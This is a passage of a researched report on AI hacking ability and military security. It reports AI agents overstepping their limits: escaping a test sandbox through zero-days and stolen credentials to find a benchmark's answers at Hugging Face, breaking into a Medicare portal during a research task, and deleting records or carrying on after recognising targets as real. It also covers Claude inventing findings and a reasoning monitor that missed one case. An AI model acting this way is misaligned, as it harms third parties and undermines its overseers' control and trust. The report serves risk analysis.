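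AI Security Institute staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Even a government body that specialises in testing AI hackers had not known about this serious fault in its own platform. However, staff directed the search and nobody was trying to stop them, so this is better evidence about the platform than about what a model could do alone.

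### Turning known flaws into exploits

Other tests give the model a known flaw and measure whether it can build an exploit for it. ExploitBench uses 41 past flaws in the part of a web browser that runs the programs on web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and its fix, and it earns credit for partial progress.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, even on the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model, warns that this score may be too high because the model may have read about the old flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw being tested, but recalled a different published flaw and used it to get in.

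OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent on it, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the Italian technology firm noze. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because the 100 per cent counts the best of five attempts at each flaw and includes the partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the model gained full control. Still, a fall of that size suggests that Astra's memory of its training data contributed a good deal to the perfect score.

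OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports a more important result, which OpenAI wasn't trying to measure. During the test on recent flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. It could not have remembered these flaws, because nobody had published them. The tests therefore show that the headline score both exaggerated the model's ability and missed part of it.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. OpenAI's announcement includes these counts, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) sets out:

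- The model reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same tools.
- It found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity.
- On ExploitGym, a collection of several hundred known flaws in various programs, it scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for the previous security model.

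A score of 100 per cent on ExploitGym is probably out of reach, so GPT-6 Cyber's result is less mediocre than it looks. The test's developers told the research group Epoch AI that they estimate only 60 to 70 per cent of the software flaws in it can give an attacker full control (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). If the same is true of the slightly different version that OpenAI ran, GPT-6 Cyber solved between 70 and 80 per cent of the solvable tasks.

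An exploit for a known flaw works only on computers that do not yet have the fix, and it is only one part of a break-in. These tests tell the model about the flaw and give it a copy of the program to practise on. They do not check whether the model could have reached a real machine or stayed there unnoticed.

### Real software

For its most demanding tests, OpenAI used a current, widely used browser and operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. OpenAI's security experts supervised only to keep the work safe and check the results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, which they normally do when working with a model. But the model did have the products' source code, access to the web, and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

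GPT-6 Astra broke out of the browser and ran its own commands on the computer after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. When attacking the operating system, the model went from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine in no more than 12 hours.

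Partly because of these results, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical".

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined the same model and came to a conclusion that sounds quite different. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the main test is FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

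| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one that let an app with read-only access to text messages alter them on an up-to-date phone. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

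Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human experts are not very good at predicting what an AI will find difficult. This makes the zero in the last row slightly less reassuring. There were only seven Elite challenges, and a model that could solve a quarter of such problems would still fail all seven about 13 per cent of the time.

OpenAI reports successful attacks on hardened products, and Irregular reports none on fully hardened targets. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two companies did not test the same targets under the same conditions. For example, in Irregular's test, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Irregular therefore doesn't count this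 as a complete break-in. In OpenAI's test, the model also got past the sandbox.

The resources were different too. OpenAI concentrated on two products and gave the model their source code, web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular gave it 226 challenges without internet access, and it failed most of them, including all seven of the hardest. Together, the results show that the model can sometimes defeat very good protection but should not be expected to do so with any given target.

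A success rate of 38 per cent is enough for a criminal who can choose his victims, but these results give no evidence that an attacker who needs to break into one of the seven Elite targets could do so.

A secure browser is also only one component of a defended network, which has other barriers and people who investigate when something looks odd. Irregular's smaller tests contain the best public evidence on whether AI can avoid detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94 to 100 on simulated network attacks. On evasion, meaning avoiding detection, it rose from 51 to 52. The figures are rough because there were only 22 tasks altogether. If they are right, AI got much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed, and an intruder in a closely watched military network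 would need to do both.

Astra did make progress on longer operations. It averaged a 59 per cent success rate on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan an attack with many stages and recover from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 27 per cent, and Epoch AI lists Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 36.7 per cent. This may be the more worrying trend, because planning over many steps is closer to what the war scenario requires than finding a single flaw.

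### Whether the Mythos results were overhyped

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview showed a leap in hacking skill, and it set up a programme worth more than $100 million to help organisations secure important software before others had similar models. Some people thought the claim was exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to any catastrophe.

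Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that the results differed by skill. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch thinks the sceptics' mistake was understandable. Some had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them. Epoch calls Mythos Preview "much better" than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, which seems likely, although the two models' intervals overlap.

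It was less sure about finding flaws in the first place. Among 21 organisations it examined, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking, thanks largely to Anthropic's programme, which could have raised the count even if the model were no better than earlier ones. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it if someone has already narrowed down where to look.

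The best test of this was on curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its developers had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly that it could tell real and serious flaws from harmless ones, which saves people a lot of checking.

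The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disputes that there was a jump and maintains that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites an early 2025 forecast of how well models would do on a programming test a year later, which turned out to be about right. But this is evidence about programming in general, and a model's hacking ability can be ahead of the trend even if its programming ability is not. By August, Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* had placed both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol well above the earlier trend in hacking.

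Being 7 months ahead of the trend means that a model as good as Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026 instead of around November. Whether it was early doesn't matter very much for the war claim, which depends much more on how long the trend continues.

It also depends on how many flaws are left to find. In Firefox, a thorough search by one strong model evidently left plenty for the next one. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to search Firefox's code and judged the model as good as elite human researchers, but GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious flaws there a few months later. Some of those flaws may not have existed when Mythos Preview looked, because Firefox's developers add new code all the time. The curl result might suggest that careful developers can leave a better hacker few flaws to find, though curl is a far smaller program than Firefox.

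## Break-ins by AI agents and by people using them

In 2026 AI agents also broke into the real computers of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Meanwhile, spies and criminals used AI against targets they had chosen themselves. The agents' break-ins matter more for the war claim because they give some evidence of what models are inclined to do.

### Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced. The test used ExploitGym, a collection of known flaws on which OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Cyber. The models chose Hugging Face as a target while pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, a good score on the test.

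The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a lot of computing power to look for a way out and found one through a zero-day in another company's software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got into its main database with stolen credentials (passwords or digital keys) and more zero-days. They did this without the source code that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in later tests.

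OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders on 21 July. The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as compromised, and the company found no sign of changes to the AI models it offers to the public. OpenAI later found that its models had also got into four accounts on other services and had used two of those accounts to relay or store data.

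Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI did, but accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about it. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. Both could be true if OpenAI's team found the activity by itself but a week late.

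### The Medicare portal

The models that attacked Hugging Face had been given a hacking task, but in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website after someone asked it to research medical spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

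OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". But Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

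OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. The agency probably isn't a well-defended target, given how long it took to notice a report of a hole in its website.

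### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the search found. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that the testing company Irregular had built. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave the models access, so they did not have to break out of anything.

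| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth; the model had tried and failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, where it downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
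| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious program it had published, and a security company's database | It kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad as these.

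In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September, it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

Its best evidence comes from re-running Mythos 5 from different points in the incident, after editing what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the attack. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the clues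 were apparently clear enough for a model that wasn't already carrying out an attack.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because the model continued attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on a real network.

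Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other AIs or tried to hide what it was doing. That makes it less likely that the models were plotting anything. The incidents suggest instead that an AI could do serious damage during what it treats as an exercise, a danger that is easy to overlook in stories about power-hungry machines. One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the tool also accepted the model's reasoning. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

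### How complete the public record is

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Another incident involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents that hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover pressure from other executives.

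Nobody outside the companies can tell how often these break-ins happen. The known cases became public because a victim noticed, a reporter found out, or a developer searched old records and published the result. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents even when it was looking for them. Failed attempts are even less likely to become public, so it is impossible to work out how often agents succeed when they try to enter real systems.

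### People using AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack in which people set the goal and used Claude to pursue it. The company attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing for a security firm. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

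The operation was less autonomous than those percentages make it sound. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring the use of its model. It could not have done this if the attackers had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

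On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were taking software that security professionals use to test their own defences and combining it with cheap, freely available models or illegally resold access to better ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a break-in at the European Commission.

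The centre said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that a typical criminal could already get everything the agents' tools gave attackers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is mainly a problem for organisations that have neglected basic security.

In December the FBI issued its own warning about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. A successful attack on a power grid would be much closer to the war scenario than the theft of health statistics. But neither warning is evidence that an AI-assisted attack has shut anything down.

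### Early evidence, or ordinary attacks made cheaper

All this can be seen as early evidence for the catastrophe accounts. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest case, because the models got past a barrier OpenAI had built to contain them, identified a company that had something they needed, and got it. OpenAI thinks the incident implies that the abilities seen in tests carry over to real-world settings. The National Cyber Security Centre has also begun to use stronger language about the models themselves, and in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

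A more sceptical view is that AI has mostly made ordinary attacks on poorly protected systems faster and cheaper. Richard Horne, who runs the centre, said in November that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as sharply as the discovery of new flaws. Three weeks later, the centre reported the marked rise in attacks but still described the methods as familiar.

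The methods used in most of the cases fit the sceptical view. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, in the three incidents it disclosed in July. The agent got into the Medicare portal without a password. The exception is Hugging Face, where the attackers used zero-days and needed to get into that particular company because they thought it had the answers. An AI trying to start a war would also need to get into particular targets, so this case is more relevant than many break-ins at whichever companies had the weakest passwords.

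The sceptical view is less convincing about the agent's behaviour. A badly protected portal explains how the agent got into Medicare's files, but not why an agent with a research assignment was trying to break into anything. Tests in which somebody orders a model to attack could not have revealed this behaviour. It would still be worrying if every organisation fixed its passwords, because a more capable agent that behaved the same way could target better-protected systems.

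On the other hand, the agents had advantages that an AI acting against its developer's wishes might not have. They ran on the developers' computers, at the developers' expense, and most had no safeguards against hacking. They mainly took data, and none of the disclosed cases involved taking control of machinery or required an agent to stay hidden in a network whose owners were hunting for it. Hugging Face, the only victim known to have detected the intrusion itself, ended it within about two days.

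None of the cases described here involved a classified network or one that controls weapons. The Medicare portal belonged to a government, but it existed to give the public statistics. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because armed forces would have good reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, and several of the victims above learned about theirs only when an AI company told them. But without a public case, any claim about AI agents getting into military systems still has to be inferred from much easier targets.

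## How military and nuclear command systems are protected, and where they have failed

To start a war by hacking, a skilled AI would still have to gain access to a particular military system and affect it in a way that could lead to war. Nobody has published a test of an AI against a real weapon or command network, so the best evidence on these two steps is what governments and their auditors have disclosed about their own defences. Nearly all of it is American. Other nuclear states publish far less, but that doesn't show that their systems are safer.

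"Military systems" covers everything from office computers to early-warning networks. The office computers handle pay, personnel and supplies, and resemble those of any large company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 of the Pentagon's business programmes, two of which had no strategy for reducing cyber threats. Aircraft, ships and missiles also run on software, and most of them exchange data with other systems. Early-warning networks use satellites and radars to look for missile launches.

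Nuclear command and control is the most closely guarded military system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the American requirements for it: "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring". These are hard to satisfy together, because the system must carry a genuine order within minutes, even after an attack, and must never carry a false one. Writers on nuclear weapons call this the always/never problem.

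A break-in at a military payroll database is hardly any evidence about how secure missile warning systems are. It is still a breach of a military system, though, and newspapers may well report that hackers have breached the Pentagon.

### What an intruder could do

What an intruder does after getting in also matters. Copying files is easiest because it leaves the system working as before, so the owners may never notice.

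Disrupting a system is harder, because the intruder has to be able to stop something from working. People usually notice when it stops, but they may not realise why. In one Pentagon test that GAO reviewed, the testers rebooted a system and its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it.

Feeding in false data is even harder. The intruder has to know what real data look like and keep the forgery consistent with whatever else the operators can see. False data also stop working once enough people doubt them, while a disruption can succeed even if everyone notices it.

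Issuing an order that others accept is the hardest of the four, because the order has to pass checks designed to catch forgeries and then people have to carry it out. Anyone who receives it could become a witness or might ask for confirmation.

This ranking is a rule of thumb, since one break-in to a badly protected system may allow several of these things at once. In another test, the team could both watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system. The ranking still helps in judging news of a breach. Most known breaches of government networks involved reading data, while an AI trying to start a war would probably need to insert false data or get its orders accepted. Disruption might be enough if it came in a crisis and a government took it for the start of an attack.

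### The protections

Armed forces keep their most sensitive networks disconnected from the internet ("air-gapped") and encrypt the messages sent over them so that anyone who intercepts one can't read it.

Encryption methods can also authenticate an order, which means proving that it came from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. An intruder who controls the communication line can still block an order, but can't forge one without the right code.

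Some nuclear equipment is safer because it is old and isolated. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear messaging system until 2019. Few hackers have experience with such a machine, and it cannot be reached over the internet. However, Unal and Lewis (2018) treat age as a source of risk in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a report for Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. They point out that the designers of early nuclear systems gave little thought to malicious hacking. Both views seem right, since an old system is hard to reach but may have few defences against someone who does reach it. The benefit of age is also temporary. The United States is developing a new land-based nuclear missile, new missile submarines and new warning satellites, and their designers will have to plan for the isolation that the old equipment had by accident.

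Other protections depend on people. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must act together, so one traitor or confused officer cannot act alone. The rule gives less protection if both people are looking at the same false data, which is why independent sensors are needed. The United States uses satellites to detect the heat of missile engines and ground radars to detect missiles in flight. If only one of these systems reports an attack, it is probably malfunctioning. Such comparisons helped officers recognise some of the false alarms of the Cold War.

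An AI that is very good at finding software flaws would have no obvious advantage against several of these protections. For example, finding a flaw in a satellite's software does not change what a ground-based radar detects.

### What official testers have found

The Pentagon's own tests of weapons in general are much less reassuring. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed 2012–2017 tests of weapons still in development. In nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing, testers found flaws serious enough to stop the weapon from doing its job.

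The testers mostly used simple tools. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Defenders were also poor at detecting the testers. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. On one system, the alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. AI models' weak scores on avoiding detection are therefore reassuring only where people monitor systems closely.

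Developers had also been slow to fix known flaws. In one case, they had fixed only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier test. Developers sometimes had good reasons for delay. One programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a fix could take months, because a bad update is much more dangerous in an aircraft than in an email system.

The tests behind GAO's findings may have understated the problem, because they did not cover every programme or the full range of threats, and a hostile state would use better tools. But they may also have overstated it for weapons now in service, since developers had a chance to fix the flaws before delivery. Some programme officials dismissed certain results as unrealistic. One system kept out remote attackers and failed only against people with physical access, which is much less alarming if guards control who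 comes near. GAO named no weapons, so readers can't tell whether any of those tested were nuclear.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had given a similar warning in *Resilient Military Systems* (2013). It concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. According to GAO, the board thought the Pentagon had taken great care to secure weapons hardware but much less to secure the computers that support it. The board worried mainly that American forces might fail to work when needed. Its findings are evidence about disruption and do not show that an outsider could make those forces act.

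DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions, stated in its report for the 2022 fiscal year that skilled attackers "readily" got around the defences at the edge of military networks. Years of its assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached those networks. This assumption underlies zero trust, an approach in which a network keeps checking every user and device, including those already inside. DOT&E thought even partial use of zero trust could help forces keep operating through an attack if they also had experienced defenders.

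DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives results for 12 systems whose survivability the office could judge. Survivability means the ability to keep working under attack by missiles, jamming or hackers. Six passed, four failed and two passed in part, and the failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

The rise from 30 to 50 per cent could easily be due to chance. If the true pass rate had stayed at 30 per cent, at least six out of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. The office also judged that testing was fully adequate for only 16 of its 26 system evaluations. One limitation it lists is that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

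Recent audits suggest that developers are not testing early enough. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than the year before had completed key cybersecurity assessments on time. The share of fast-track programmes that had done so or planned to also fell, from 3 of 12 to 4 of 19, but this decline is too small to mean much, since one more programme would have reversed it. Some projects plan to run important tests only after production has started, when flaws are harder to fix.

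Most weapons programmes also had no zero trust strategy. Several said this was because their weapon had no network connection. That could be a good reason, but experts and test officials told GAO in 2018 that programmes generally did not understand all the ways information entered and left their systems. GAO's annual assessment mostly records whether programmes followed good practice, so it can't show how many weapons an attacker could get into.

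There may soon be less evidence of any kind. In 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut nearly 100 civilian posts at DOT&E. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO thinks troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" because the remaining staff have to oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise.

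### The public record on nuclear systems

Nobody outside government can say how well nuclear command systems would do in tests like these. In June 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general finished an evaluation of whether the United States could keep control of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public page for DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) has little more than the title and a notice that the report is not available, even in redacted form.

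The independent experts Unal and Lewis described the likelihood of attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems as "relatively high and increasing", the trade publication Professional Security reported. They were particularly concerned that leaders might unwittingly rely on false data and launch weapons. Even if attempts are likely, however, they may not succeed. In a separate article, *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), Unal wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities", including virtual or physical access to closed networks, and that states had not yet carried one out.

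An AI might match or surpass a state's skilled hackers but lack the state's spies, front companies and years to prepare.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, gathered former officials, military leaders and technical experts to study the same problem. The group's report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), recommends better computers but also, according to NTI's summary, talks with Russia and changes to "U.S. nuclear policies and posture". The reasoning is that if nobody can guarantee that warning systems are free of intruders, leaders should not have to act on a warning within minutes. More time to decide would help whether the false data came from a state, an AI or a broken computer chip.

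No hacker is publicly known to have gained the power to launch a nuclear weapon. Even allowing for secrecy, this is some evidence that it is hard to do, because several capable intelligence services have had decades and strong reasons to try to break into these systems. But most of them would have been looking for ways to read or disable an enemy's system, since very few governments would want to launch an enemy's weapons.

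### Two isolated networks that failed

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. Malware on the drive spread through the networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and reached both classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, made the details of the incident public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) and called it "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever".

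The case shows that malicious software can get onto classified military networks through the careless use of a flash drive. By Lynn's account, the program was in a position to send military plans to a foreign power. He did not write that it had sent any, or that it had interfered with any weapon. The danger was that an attacker could read military information, the easiest of the four effects to achieve.

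Someone must have carried Stuxnet across the air gap to Iran's centrifuges on a portable device, knowingly or not. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet showed that an intruder can do physical damage behind an air gap while feeding false data to the people in charge. It depended on detailed knowledge of one plant, which its makers must have spent a long time collecting. The program also spread to computers far outside Iran, and security researchers found it in 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

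Its false data were also easier to pass off as real because they showed normal readings, which give nobody a reason to check. To start a war, an intruder would have to fake evidence of an attack, and officers who see a report of an attack start comparing one sensor with another.

### What AI changed for encryption in 2026

Encryption is the protection that greater intelligence would most obviously help an attacker defeat, because breaking a code can be a purely mathematical problem, solved without physical access to a guarded site. In 2026, AI models began to make discoveries in this field that human experts had missed.

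*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed it for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

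HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had been using HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented some. But it shows that two years without a successful attack by human experts is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods intended to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper presents a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

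The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than codemakers would like. As an illustration, for a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2^1000 steps and a quasi-polynomial one about 2^100. Even 2^100 steps is far too many for any computer, so a major theoretical advance can leave existing codes safe in practice.

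The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an expert panel, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards of this type. These standards matter to military networks because the US National Security Agency has selected both for systems that handle classified information. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST, the US agency that sets them, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

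In the same week, US officials called for a faster switch to the new standards because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The discoveries could matter more than HAWK or the lattice attack because they concern cryptography that people rely on today, but outsiders can't judge how serious they are until somebody publishes the details.

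An adversary that broke a widely used encryption method would most likely be able to read messages, including old ones it had recorded and stored. It could forge orders only if they were authenticated with that method. Two people who have exchanged a random secret code by hand can authenticate a message without relying on any of the mathematical problems that the AI models attacked. Armed forces can also replace a weak method once they know about it, though some would probably be slow, since testing a change to a weapon can take months.

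### Replacing soldiers with a single point of failure

Stefan Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces may themselves remove the human protections to fight faster and more cheaply. Torges wrote the article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

In an ordinary chain of command, a general orders the capture of an island, and officers at each level turn the order into smaller ones, until somebody steers a ship to a particular place. The system works because people obey, but they also have a little room for judgement. A captain can question an order that makes no sense, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A corrupted order from the top therefore does not automatically reach every weapon.

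AI systems that always obey could replace the people at the bottom of the chain of command. Torges thinks this has begun, with aircraft designed so that one pilot directs several drones. Human pilots in place of those drones could hesitate to carry out an order. In the next stage, a lead drone receives a general objective and instructs the others. Automation could in principle continue up the chain of command until one person commands an entirely automated force. Anyone who gained control of that person's position would control the whole force, whether a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, or the AI system itself if it had the wrong goals.

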